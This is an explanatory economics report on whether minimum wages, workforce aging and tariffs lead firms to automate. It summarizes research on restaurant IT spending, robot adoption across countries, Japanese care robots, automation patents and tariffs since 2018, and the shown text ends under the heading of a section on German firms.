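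More IT spending doesn't always mean more automation. IT budgets cover printers, Wi-Fi equipment and technical support as well as kiosks and software that replaces routine work. The businesses also bought about two extra personal computers each, which may have helped employees work faster without taking over their tasks. Still, employment was 2.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the drop was largest in industries with the most routine work. Those industries also tend to pay low wages, so their labor costs may have risen more, which could explain part of the pattern.

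Gustafson and Kotter found that total investment fell in the same industries. This fall and the higher IT budgets can both be true if businesses spend more on software for their existing branches while opening fewer new ones.

### Employment in automatable jobs

Few data sets record which machines a restaurant owns, so some economists look for signs of automation in employment data. They classify low-wage occupations by how easily technology could do the work, then check which occupations shrink after a minimum wage increase. Lordan and Neumark (2018) and Aaronson and Phelan (2019) both did this. According to Dai and Qiu's summary of these studies, after states raised their minimum wages, the share of low-wage employment in occupations that technology can easily replace fell, while the share in occupations that technology complements rose.

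Aaronson and Phelan found the effect only for routine mental tasks, such as taking payments, and Ashenfelter and Jurajda write that it may not extend to routine manual work. This fits the technology on sale at the time, when a shop could buy a self-checkout machine far more easily than a robot that fills shelves.

This evidence is indirect because the share of automatable jobs can fall without any new machine. Suppose a town has 100 low-wage workers, 40 of them in automatable jobs. If kiosks replace five cashiers, the share falls from 40 percent to 37 percent (35 of 95). If instead a discount store closes, laying off eight cashiers and two other workers, the share falls to 36 percent (32 of 90) without any automation. The share would also fall if customers moved from local shops to online ones, or if a manager gave cashiers cleaning and cooking duties and changed their job titles.

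Employment data can also miss automation. If an AI system takes drive-through orders and the former order-taker breads chicken under the same job title, the figures don't change. Growth in occupations that complement technology makes automation a more likely explanation than closures alone, but it could also mean that employers chose more skilled staff once the wage gap narrowed.

### How chain-wide adoption hides a local effect

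Nearly all of these studies compare places where the minimum wage rose with places where it did not. This method works well when each restaurant or shop chooses its own equipment. A national chain may choose one system for all its restaurants, since it pays the development cost once and wants the same menu, training and repairs everywhere. A wage increase in one state can then affect the equipment used across the whole chain.

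Suppose a chain has 1,000 restaurants, 100 of them in one state. An AI system would save each restaurant 2,600 hours of work a year (50 a week). The system costs $30,000 a year to run in each restaurant, plus $7 million a year for the chain to develop and maintain. The state then raises labor cost there from $14 to $20 an hour.

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving per restaurant in the state, after running costs | $6,400 | $22,000 |
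| Yearly saving per restaurant elsewhere, after running costs | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Total saving across the chain | $6.40 million | $7.96 million |
| Development and maintenance | $7 million | $7 million |
| The chain's choice | Keeps its order-takers | Installs AI in all 1,000 restaurants |

The chain would lose money on the system if it used it only in the state that raised wages, because 100 restaurants would save just $2.2 million. But once the chain has developed the system, it saves every restaurant more than it costs to run there. The wage increase has caused 1,000 restaurants to automate, but a researcher comparing the state with its neighbors would find no effect.

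The McDonald's result could reflect this kind of decision. It shows that higher minimum wages did not bring kiosks to particular restaurants sooner, but it does not show whether they led the company to introduce kiosks nationally. Dai and Qiu's results could also hide such an effect. The increase they found in IT budgets came from firms with 50 to 499 employees, and they found no clear effect in larger firms. They suggest that large firms can absorb higher wages by moving money between branches, but note that McDonald's and Wendy's may set technology budgets centrally.

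Dai and Qiu tested for such spillovers by checking whether businesses in the unaffected states increased their IT budgets if their parent company also operated in a state that had raised wages. The estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 0.86 percent of revenue in either direction. That is larger than the main effect of 0.51 percent, so the test can't rule out a large spillover. But their highest estimate, $66,808 a year, comes from comparing businesses that belong to the same company. At least some companies must therefore give more of their technology budget to places where labor costs have risen.

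To measure the effect on a whole chain, researchers would have to compare chains that have many restaurants in states where wages are rising to chains that have few there. There are only a few large chains to compare, so decisions made for reasons unrelated to wages, such as Chick-fil-A's, could easily sway the result.

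## Aging workforces and the spread of robots

Comparing neighboring states misses the effect of a wage increase when a chain responds by installing the same system everywhere. Comparing whole countries reduces this problem, and aging makes this possible. Everyone who will be 40 in 2040 is already alive, so firms can foresee a shortage of workers long before it begins. No government created the shortage to promote automation, and robot prices did not affect birth rates in the 1950s.

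An aging workforce presents employers with a choice similar to the one they face when a policy raises labor costs. They may respond more strongly to aging than to a policy that makes labor equally scarce, because no government can undo the low birth rates of forty years ago. If the scarcity comes from an immigration limit, a firm can postpone buying a machine in case the next government reverses the limit.

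### Robots in 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the growth of industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging by the change from 1990 to 2025 in the number of people over 56 for each person aged 21 to 55, using United Nations forecasts for 2025. They used a forecast because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a factory buying one in 2013 has to consider how many workers it will find until 2025. Between 1990 and 2025, the ratio rises by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States.

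The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the countries that were aging faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half. The groups differ less in proportion, since robots per worker grew almost sixfold in the first and almost fivefold in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the link with aging also holds for percentage growth.

Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation between countries in robot adoption, but that is not the share of robots that aging caused. The number of robots multiplied even in countries where the workforce was aging slowly, so something else, such as better and cheaper machines, must have driven much of the growth everywhere.

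After adjustment for income, population, schooling and the initial age structure, 10 extra points of aging were associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period, compared with an average increase of about 3. Germany and the United States differ by roughly 20 points of aging. A gap of that size corresponds to 3 more robots per thousand workers, with a margin of error from about 1 to 5, which is about half of the difference in robot growth between the two countries. The estimate falls by about a fifth after further adjustment for each country's initial levels of robots and manufacturing.

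Workers may move to countries with thriving factories, which would make those countries younger and distort the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as an instrument for aging, and the estimate hardly changed. Aging before 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993. The aging expected between 2015 and 2025 matters as much as the aging that had happened by 2015, so firms seem to have bought robots partly because they expected labor shortages.

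The evidence from within the United States is weaker. Across 722 local labor markets, a 10-point increase in aging raised the chance that an area had a robot integrator (a company that installs and programs robots) by about 6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 20 percent. But this result appears only when birth rates are used as an instrument for aging, and a simple comparison shows little or no link.

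### Why middle-aged workers matter most

The pattern depends on the supply of people who do physical production work, not on the size of the population. Most of these workers are under 55, and in American data their number relative to office and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo account for their ratio of older to middle-aged people, neither population growth nor the share of people over 65 predicts how many robots a country adds.

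A factory can therefore run short of workers while the total workforce stays the same size. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, and 20 percent of the middle-aged ones and 10 percent of the older ones do production work. With 700 middle-aged and 300 older workers, the town has 170 production workers. With 500 of each, it has 150, or 12 percent fewer. Factories then have to offer higher pay to attract production workers, and more tasks cross the adoption threshold.

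Other evidence supports this account. Where robots spread in the United States, workers aged 35 to 54 bore most of the losses in jobs and pay. In areas that aged faster, manufacturing pay rose relative to other pay, especially for manual workers.

The response to aging also varied by industry, as the response after 1964 varied by crop. A 10-point increase in aging added about 0.25 robots a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, and 0.05 in textiles, which rely on them less. Aging also had a larger effect in industries where robots could do more of the tasks.

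Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that labor market institutions such as union bargaining, employment protection and labor taxes were associated with more robot adoption, presumably because these institutions raise labor costs. This result bears more directly on policy, but it is a correlation, since they used the institutions only as controls and did not isolate their effects.

### Industry mix, cheap capital and subsidies

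Germany and South Korea lead in robot use partly because they make many cars and electronics, and those industries use robots heavily whatever the age of the workforce. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also find the link with aging when they compare the same industry across countries. The 19 industries they compare are broad, so factories in the same industry still make somewhat different products from country to country.

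Aging could also encourage firms to adopt robots by making capital cheaper. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which lowers interest rates and leads firms to invest more. A factory might then buy a robot because it can borrow cheaply, even if it can easily find workers. But cheap borrowing should lead firms to buy more of every kind of equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging countries imported relatively more robots, automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but not more manual machine tools or computers. A shortage of production workers explains that pattern better than cheap borrowing does.

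Subsidies are harder to rule out. Japan pays companies to develop robots for elderly care, but its robots do not affect the main result because Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded the country over a change in how its figures counted robots. South Korea is in the sample, and it had the fastest aging and the fastest growth in robots. Limiting the influence of South Korea and other unusual countries makes some estimates smaller, but all remain statistically significant. China's Made in China 2025 plan, which made robotics a priority, dates from 2015, after the robot counts end.

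None of these checks measures subsidies directly. A government may subsidize robots because its workforce is aging. In that case aging still leads to more robots, but the result is weaker evidence of what employers would do without public money.

The figures are also old. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1, Japan 13.8 and the United States 8.4. Wabenga Yango cites industry figures showing that the world's stock of industrial robots has since grown several times over, so most robots now in use are newer than the data behind the 35 percent estimate. If countries that are aging slowly have bought many of the new ones, the link between aging and robot use may be weaker today.

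### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan's nursing homes are severely short of staff, and robots there seem to help workers more than they replace them. Care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese average, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, 7 percent above the average minimum wage. The government sets the homes' fees, so a home cannot charge residents more to pay for higher wages. It also sets staffing ratios, which limit how many workers robots could replace.

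The robots include sensors that monitor residents, devices that help staff lift them, and walking aids. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than other homes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). But homes with robots also seemed better managed, and good managers may buy robots and also attract staff for other reasons.

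Eggleston and colleagues therefore used subsidies as an instrument, measured by the number of care robots that each of Japan's prefectures (regional governments) planned to subsidize. Some prefectures began paying part of the cost of these robots from 2015. In 2017 they typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. Before the subsidies, prefectures that later offered them resembled those that did not. The staffing data come from a 2017 survey of about 860 homes, according to Stanford University (2026).

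Robots made it easier for nursing homes to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. These estimates apply to homes that bought robots because of a small subsidy. The subsidy covers half the price of a 200,000-yen robot but only a tenth of the price of a million-yen one, so the results probably apply more to cheap robots than to expensive ones.

The evidence on pay is mixed. The World Economic Forum article reports that homes with robots were more likely to say they were trying to raise wages to keep staff, which may again reflect better management. A 2021 draft of the nursing-home study found that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses, and suggested that their workload had become lighter. The 2026 version does not list the drop in pay among its main findings.

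Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, 2025) followed nursing homes over time and also found that employment and retention rose with robot adoption. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for care workers without regular contracts. According to the Cato Institute's brief of the same name on the study, robots may have freed staff to spend more time on care, but robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

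These studies measure how robots affected staffing, not whether the shortage led homes to buy robots, but they complicate Acemoglu's theory, in which scarce labor discourages technology that complements workers. A lifting device can be worth more during a shortage because it prevents workers from leaving. In a government survey, 14 percent of people who had quit care work cited back pain. If a shortage doubles the cost of replacing a worker, a device that prevents one departure a year saves the home twice as much. Labor scarcity can therefore speed up adoption without reducing the number of jobs, and a count of robots alone would not show whether they replaced workers or helped retain them.

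### Patents and the wages that customers pay

Aging is also linked to the development and export of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a 20-percentage-point increase in aging raises robotics patents by about a quarter relative to other patents and more than doubles robots' share of a country's industrial goods exports. They found no such increase in patents for computers, nanotechnology or drugs.

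San found that farm patents responded similarly to a shortage of workers, but neither study measured how invention responds to wages. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. Many such firms sell their machines to companies around the world, so the wages that matter to them are the ones their customers pay.

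Hémous and colleagues identified automation patents by calculating the share of patents in each narrow category of machinery that contained terms such as "robot" or "numerical control". They classed roughly the top 5 percent of categories as automation.

They then estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had filed machinery patents before 1995. Filing is expensive, so firms usually file only where they expect to sell. They gave larger economies more weight and combined the weights with wages in 41 countries.

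Suppose that one German machine maker makes 40 percent of its sales in the United States and another makes 10 percent. If wages are similar everywhere and American wages rise by 10 percent, the average wage paid by customers rises by about 4 percent for the first firm and 1 percent for the second. If the first firm then files more automation patents than the second, a German tax change that affects both equally cannot be the cause. Another change in the United States, such as a boom that raises both wages and demand for machines, could still be responsible. But a general boom would probably have increased other machinery patents too, and those patents did not clearly respond to wages at the firms studied.

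When the wages of their customers' low-skilled workers rose by 1 percent, firms filed between 2 and 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Higher wages for skilled workers had the opposite effect, probably because customers need skilled workers to program and maintain the machines. The table shows three of the main estimates. The last column adds the two effects to estimate what would happen if all wages rose together.

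| Wages compared | Low-skilled pay up 1% | High-skilled pay up 1% | Both up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All markets | +3.0% | −2.2% | +0.7% |
| All markets, firms from the same country | +2.2% | −2.8% | −0.6% |
| Foreign markets only, firms from the same country | +4.2% | −4.5% | −0.3% |

The combined effect is usually much smaller than the effect of low-skilled pay alone, although it is about 3.1 percent in one version with more controls. A payroll tax that adds the same percentage to everyone's labor cost may therefore do little to encourage the invention of machinery. A minimum wage should do more, because it raises only low pay. In data from 22 countries, Hémous and colleagues found that a 1 percent higher minimum wage led to between 1.4 and 2.6 percent more automation patents, although the lowest of these estimates is not statistically significant.

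These figures all cover machines that mostly replace low-skilled workers. Rising pay for skilled workers might instead encourage the invention of AI, and the researchers call for studies of that question, according to idw, a German science news service.

### Germany's labor market reforms

Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide a test of the opposite case, in which policy held down labor costs. The reforms cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened the rules on temporary work and reduced social contributions for low-paid jobs. Low-skilled labor costs stopped rising, while the cost of skilled workers kept growing. If expensive labor encourages automation patents, firms that sold machines in Germany should have filed fewer such patents after the reforms.

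Hémous and colleagues left out German firms, which the reforms could have affected in other ways, and compared foreign firms by how much of their market was in Germany. Automation patents had been rising slightly faster at firms with more of their market in Germany, but after 2005 the trend reversed. By 2010, a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany was filing roughly a quarter fewer automation patents, relative to 2005, than a similar firm with no German market. Other machinery patents did not show the same reversal.

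This fall is too large to confirm the elasticity. Low-skilled wages in Germany fell by about 12 percent relative to skilled wages, compared with the rest of the world. Hémous and colleagues multiply this by an elasticity of 2.5 to predict a fall of about 31 percent, which they say matches the result, but that calculation applies to a firm that sells only in Germany. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, the predicted fall is about 3 percent. The evidence from the reforms therefore supports the direction of the effect, but something else probably contributed to its size. The gap between exposed and unexposed firms narrowed after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, although the global recession may have distorted the later years.

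### How expensive labor in one country improves machines everywhere

A machine maker that improves a product for customers with high wages can also sell it to other customers. German and Japanese producers supplied more than 80 percent of the 381,000 robots that firms worldwide installed in 2017, according to figures cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Germany and Japan both have aging workforces, but the robots went to more than 50 countries.

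A firm can decide to automate because a machine has improved, even if its own labor cost has not changed. In the example at the start, the firm paying $20 an hour would automate if rising wages abroad led an inventor to cut a machine's cost from $16 to $14.

A country needs a large market to have much influence on inventors. In the data of Hémous and colleagues, the United States makes up about 21 percent of the average firm's market. A 10 percent rise in American low-skilled wages would raise the average low-skilled wage paid by that firm's customers by about 2 percent, which implies 4 to 10 percent more automation patents if skilled wages stay the same. A single state's minimum wage would have far less effect.

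New inventions can also lead to others. Hémous and colleagues found that firms patent more automation when inventors around them have produced more of it. They simulated a 10 percent fall in skilled pay relative to low-skilled pay in every country from 1995 to 2009. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents rose by about 2 percentage points from the wage change alone, and by 4.3 points when earlier inventions could also encourage later ones. They caution that this is not a forecast, because the new machines would themselves change wages.

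Robots developed in response to aging may hurt workers more in the countries that import them than in the countries that develop them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, aging makes production workers scarcer, so the robots a country develops in response do not leave these workers with lower wages than before. A country with a younger workforce can adopt the same robots without having a shortage of workers, and there they may reduce both wages and jobs.

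Comparisons between countries miss this part of the effect. If aging in Germany leads to a better robot that factories in Germany and the United States both buy, robot use rises in both countries, and the gap in robot use between them may not change.

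## Tariffs and the return of factories, 2018 to 2026

A tariff taxes imported goods, which reduces the savings from having lower-paid workers abroad make them. It does not raise any worker's pay, but a company that responds by moving production to a high-wage country has to pay that country's wages, so it may build the new factory with more machines and fewer people. *Tariffs, automation and inequality* (Nguyen-Tien, 2025) argues that President Trump's tariffs may speed up automation in this way instead of restoring American jobs, and that developing countries will lose export industries that helped lift millions of people out of poverty.

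The United States raised tariffs sharply in 2018 and 2019 and again in 2025, both times partly to revive manufacturing. Many voters blame the loss of manufacturing jobs on trade rather than machines.

### How a factory can return without its workers

Suppose a company pays $10, including shipping, for a part that workers abroad make by hand. Making the part in the United States would cost $14 by hand or $12 on an automated line.

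| Tariffs | Imported part | Made by hand in the US | Automated in the US | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $14.00 | $12.00 | Import |
| 15% on the part | $11.50 | $14.00 | $12.00 | Import |
| 25% on the part | $12.50 | $14.00 | $12.00 | Automated US line |
| 25% on the part, plus tariffs on robots and components | $12.50 | $14.30 | $12.70 | Import |

With a 25 percent tariff, the company moves production to the United States, but only because it can automate. Without the automated line, the tariff would have to exceed 40 percent for the company to move. In the last row, other tariffs also raise the cost of the American factory, so production stays abroad.

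When a tariff leads a company to make a part on an automated line in the United States instead of importing it, American employment rises slightly, because nobody made the part there before. The machines replace foreign workers, so a tariff can speed up automation and still create some American jobs, though fewer than the same work supports abroad.

In 2016, for example, the heating and cooling company Carrier planned to move furnace production from Indianapolis to Mexico. Trump threatened it with a tariff during his election campaign, and after he won, the company agreed to keep about 800 factory jobs in Indiana in return for $7 million in state incentives. That December, Greg Hayes, then head of Carrier's parent company, United Technologies, told CNBC that the company would invest $16 million to automate the plant and that this would ultimately mean fewer jobs.

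Spread over ten years, $16 million is $1.6 million a year, ignoring interest. If a worker in Indiana costs $60,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the investment pays for itself by replacing about 27 workers. If a worker in Mexico costs $12,000, it would have to replace about 133, so the same machines can be worth buying in Indianapolis but not in Mexico.

The Carrier case shows little about how tariffs work in general, because the threatened tariff was never imposed and the state helped pay to keep the plant in Indianapolis. The company also moved several hundred other jobs from the city to Mexico, so the size of its workforce does not show how many people the machines replaced.

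By 2025 the government itself expected returning factories to rely on machines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CBS that April that assembly work such as putting together iPhones would come to America and that machines would do it. He said Americans would work in the new factories as mechanics, electricians and heating and cooling specialists, according to palabra's *Tariffs vs. Robots*, and predicted "the greatest resurgence of jobs in American history". Both predictions could come true only if companies built a very large number of factories. Tesla's plant in Texas, which opened in 2021, employs fewer than 3,000 assembly workers to make up to 300,000 vehicles a year, while Ford's older Chicago plant needs nearly 5,000 to make as many. (The comparison is rough, because carmakers differ in how much work they leave to suppliers.)

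### Why companies may stay abroad or delay

A company can avoid a tariff on one country by moving production to another country with low wages. Ossa and Redding (2026) report that recent American tariffs led to a large shift of supply chains from China to third countries. A company that moves a factory from China to Vietnam still has cheap labor, so it has little new reason to automate.

Automated factories also need workers, and lower wages abroad can keep a factory there. Óscar Cázares, whose company makes dashboards and door panels in Mexico, told palabra that he had decided against moving production to the United States. His top operators earn $25,000 to $30,000 a year, and he would have to pay at least $80,000 for the same job there. Labor once made up as much as 90 percent of an auto parts maker's costs, he said, and now makes up 30 percent or less. Automation has therefore reduced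 the savings from producing in Mexico but has not eliminated them.

Uncertainty about whether a tariff will last is a further obstacle. In the example above, the American line saves 50 cents per part while the 25 percent tariff lasts, but costs $2 more per part than importing if a court or a later president removes the tariff. A company that must commit before knowing the outcome should build the line only if it is more than 80 percent sure the tariff will stay. American tariffs have rarely been that predictable. When new duties on Canadian goods took effect in October 2026, the government had just removed 22 product categories from the list and added about 100, according to Newsroom America.

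Tariffs can also make the machines themselves more expensive. The United States imports most of its factory robots, as the White House acknowledges (Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports the figure as part of the case for restricting them). It also imports about half of its machine tools, worth $5.8 billion of a market of $11.4 billion in 2025, according to Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*

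Under the threshold rule introduced earlier, a 10 percent rise in machine cost exactly cancels the effect of a 10 percent rise in labor cost. When labor costs $22 an hour, a firm automates a task if the machine cost is $16 but keeps the worker if tariffs raise that cost to $17.60. A tariff on robots would raise the cost of automating a task by less than the tariff rate, because that cost also includes installation and programming.

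As of early December 2026, the United States has no special tariff on robots. The government opened an investigation into robots and industrial machinery in September 2025, and on October 28, 2026, Trump chose to negotiate with trading partners first. The talks can run until April 26, 2027, and tariffs remain possible afterwards. Robots and AI data centers both need chips, and in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of them and opened talks about the rest, according to AiSeek's *Trump opts for trade talks, not immediate tariffs* (2026).

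Finally, a tariff protects companies that already produce at home, which can then raise their prices instead of cutting their costs. *On automation, labor reallocation and welfare* models the spread of robots in the United States and finds that rising markups (the gap between a company's prices and its costs) slow robot adoption. That fits the evidence from Turkey, where a higher minimum wage led to more robot imports in industries with more competition.

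### Trade uncertainty and robots in American industries

Trade uncertainty gives companies a reason to wait, but it may still increase automation overall. *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2024) models manufacturers that buy components at home or abroad. In the model, American component makers can use either unskilled workers or robots operated by skilled workers.

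In the model, manufacturers turn to domestic suppliers to reduce their risk when trade costs become harder to predict. The extra orders make robots more profitable for those suppliers. Households also save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates and makes robots cheaper to finance. But suppliers can gain by waiting for the uncertainty to pass before they buy robots. When the model is fitted to the American economy, the extra orders and cheaper credit outweigh the benefit of waiting, and automation increases.

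In this model, unskilled pay falls and unemployment rises even as production returns, because employers who can install robots have a stronger position in wage negotiations. Skilled workers earn more because firms need skilled labor to use the robots.

Firooz and colleagues compared these predictions with data on robots in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2004 to 2018. They measured uncertainty about trade policy by how often major newspapers discussed it, and an industry's exposure by the value of its imported components relative to its output in 2004. When uncertainty rose, the more exposed industries added more robots per worker and cut their use of imported components more.

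If the newspaper measure doubles, the estimates imply that robots per worker rise about 20 percent more in an industry whose imported components equal 15 percent of its output than in one where they equal 10 percent. They also imply that the share of imported components falls about 3 percent more in the first industry. The margin of error for the robot figure runs from roughly 10 to 30 percent, and the true margin is probably wider because there are so few industries.

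The researchers call this evidence suggestive and do not claim that uncertainty caused the increase in robots. Their measure of uncertainty is national, so it is the same for every industry, and it rises and falls with a few political events. Anything else that encouraged import-heavy industries to automate in those years, such as better robots for electronics, could have produced the same pattern.

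Firooz, Leduc and colleagues (2025) extended the data to 2022 in *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?*, a letter for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They again found more robots and fewer imported components in exposed industries, along with higher productivity. The effect on employment was close to zero. They warn that some estimates are imprecise and that comparing industries does not show the effect on the whole economy. Other research finds that trade uncertainty reduces investment and production across the whole economy.

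The 2024 draft reports a worse outcome for jobs. It estimates the effect of uncertainty on employment through robots alone and finds a clear reduction. But this method assumes that uncertainty affects jobs only by changing the number of robots, and a factory might also lay people off because it has lost a foreign supplier or customer. When Firooz and colleagues measured the link between uncertainty and employment directly, they could not distinguish it from zero. In the two-industry example, employment in the more exposed industry falls by about 0.5 percent relative to the other, with a margin of error from a 2 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.

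Researchers disagree about whether automation brings production home. Dachs and colleagues (2019) studied 1,700 firms in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and found that those investing in advanced digital manufacturing were more likely to have moved production back from abroad. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025) found that industries that add robots produce more, but do not substantially change how much they buy at home and abroad. Robots may make it possible for companies to bring production back, but not give them enough reason to do so.

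### Why a permanent tariff might slow automation

In *Tariffs, Automation, and Business Dynamism*, Auray, Devereux and Eyquem (2026) conclude instead that a permanent tariff makes automation less attractive. In their model, either workers or robots can do routine tasks, and companies can enter the market when demand rises. The tariff leads customers to buy more domestic goods, but production shifts toward routine workers.

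In the model, the tariff weakens the incentive to automate mainly because it makes imported goods more expensive, which raises consumer prices faster than the cost of making one more unit at home. A robot that reduces this production cost then saves less in real terms.

The tariff also reduces output per company, partly because it temporarily encourages new companies to enter. This probably discourages automation too, since robots have high fixed costs. Suppose an automated line costs $100,000 a year and saves $1 per unit. A single domestic company that sells 120,000 units gains $20,000 a year by installing it. If a tariff raises domestic production by 50%, to 180,000 units, but a second company enters and takes half of the sales, each company sells 90,000 units. Each would then lose $10,000 a year on the line, so neither installs it.

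The two models make different assumptions about the policy and about how companies respond:

| | Firooz and colleagues | Auray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in policy | Trade costs become harder to predict | A permanent tariff |
| Demand for domestic goods | Rises | Rises |
| Main influence on automation | More orders and lower interest rates make robots more profitable | Lower real production costs make robots save less |
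| Use of robots | Rises | Falls |

Demand shifts toward domestic producers in both models, so that shift alone cannot explain why automation rises in one and falls in the other. In the uncertainty model, part of the increase in robots comes from precautionary saving, which a permanent and predictable tariff would not cause. A permanent tariff also removes the benefit of waiting, which by itself should encourage automation. The fall in automation in the second model must therefore come from its assumptions about costs and companies, and a version with few new competitors and large factories might produce a different result.

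It is also unclear how long the slowdown lasts. Auray and colleagues described it as temporary in an earlier version of their paper, but in the current version they describe a persistent shift toward routine labor.

Auray and colleagues report that evidence from the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 supports their account of how work shifts between robots and people. Firooz and colleagues report the opposite pattern in industry data covering some of the same years. One possible reason is that the industries they class as exposed use many imported components. Tariffs on those components raise the industries' costs, whereas the model of a permanent tariff mainly concerns protection for domestic producers. Tariffs can do both to the same factory, for instance by protecting a carmaker from foreign cars while taxing its imported steel.

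### Factory jobs after the tariffs of 2018

In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs* (2019), Federal Reserve economists Flaaen and Pierce separately measured how much the tariffs protected each American industry from imports, how much they raised the cost of its imported materials, and how much the industry lost from other countries' retaliatory tariffs.

Protection from imports slightly increased factory employment. Higher material costs and retaliation reduced it by more, so employment in the industries with the most overall exposure fell relative to less exposed industries. In the later version of their study, Flaaen and Pierce also found that unemployment rose in the most exposed counties relative to others, and that fewer people there were working or looking for work.

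The scale effect could explain these job losses without any automation. Perrigo (2025), in *Trump Wants Tariffs to Bring Back U.S. Jobs*, reports that the 2018 tariffs led to no major increase in automation. This is consistent with the San Francisco letter, because exposed industries can add robots faster than others without a major increase nationwide.

When Trump announced the tariffs of April 2025, Daron Acemoglu told Perrigo that in the short run they would cause so much disruption that few companies would invest in automation or much else. If the tariffs lasted, he said, companies would have to bring some production home, but "they will do it via AI and robots". Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, expected more automation than after the 2018 tariffs because AI had improved. Acemoglu was more cautious about the technology and thought robots that could adapt to complex surroundings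 were at least ten years away.

### Robots, equipment and jobs since 2025

Despite the disruption, companies installed 38,400 industrial robots in the United States in 2025, 12 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, North American companies ordered 10,989 robots, 24.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to trade association figures reported in O'Shei's *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (2026).

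Tariffs do not explain the timing well. Lincicome (2026), in *American Manufacturing Is Surging–Despite Tariffs, Not Because of Them*, calculates that the average duty on manufactured imports peaked at 12.1 percent in October 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the average fell below 8 percent. Factory output, which had stagnated, then grew faster. Lincicome, a critic of tariffs at the Cato Institute, thinks other causes contributed more to the growth than the fall in tariffs did. However, companies may take a year or more to order robots in response to a tariff, so some of the 2026 orders could still be a response to the 2025 tariffs.

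Robot orders from semiconductor and electronics companies rose by 97.6 percent. Computers and electronics are among the industries with the least tariff protection, according to Lincicome, but they are growing because technology companies are spending trillions of dollars on AI data centers. AI is therefore contributing to factory automation in these industries by raising demand for hardware, regardless of labor costs.

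Auto parts suppliers are a more plausible case of tariffs causing automation. Their robot orders rose by 90.4 percent, while carmakers' orders rose by only 7.5 percent, though a few large customers can swing a single quarter's orders. Lincicome reports that the American auto industry, which has moderate protection, has increased its output since 2024 while cutting jobs, as one would expect if machines were replacing workers. But its investment and production capacity have hardly changed, which does not suggest that it has built many new automated plants.

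Two other policies could explain some of the orders. A 2025 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which made machines cheaper compared with workers. The investigation into robot imports also gave companies a reason to order before a tariff could raise the price. These early orders would bring automation forward by months and might be followed by fewer orders.

The evidence from investment is also mixed. Inflation-adjusted imports of capital goods other than vehicles rose 39 percent between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This category includes servers and electrical gear for data centers as well as factory machines, and Lincicome attributes most of the rise to AI. Private spending on factory construction has fallen substantially since its 2024 peak, though it should be among the first measures to rise if tariffs were bringing back large numbers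 of factories.

A forthcoming study by Jason Miller and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the 2025 tariffs, using five regional Federal Reserve surveys of manufacturers. According to Lincicome's summary, the tariffs raised the prices companies paid for materials by more than the prices they charged. New orders fell as a result, and employment and capital investment fell even more. If the tariffs had prompted automation, spending on equipment would normally have risen as employment fell. The drop in both suggests that manufacturers were cutting back, although some companies could have bought more robots even as total investment fell.

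There is little sign that the tariffs have increased factory employment. A 2025 column on the research site VoxEU concluded that they had little or no positive effect, according to the Robotics and Automation News article *Authoritative economic thinktank report finds tariffs have ‘no effect’*. The White House pointed to a "wave of new hiring" in a July 2026 survey of purchasing managers, but that survey counts how many companies report an increase, not how many people they hire. If one large company laid off 1,000 workers and two small ones hired five each, the survey would show an increase even though total employment fell.

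Acemoglu's first prediction has only partly held up, because companies built fewer factories but bought more robots. His second prediction depends on tariffs lasting, and by mid-2026 the average tariff had fallen by about a third from its peak.

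## Direct evidence on AI: unfilled vacancies in Germany and a payroll tax rise in Britain

Evidence about harvesters, kiosks and factory robots only partly applies to AI. A robot is expensive to buy and install, whereas an office can start using a language model with a monthly subscription. AI also does different work, mostly desk work. Few researchers have tested whether labor costs affect AI adoption, and the most thorough study is about a labor shortage that was not caused by policy.

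### German firms that could not fill vacancies

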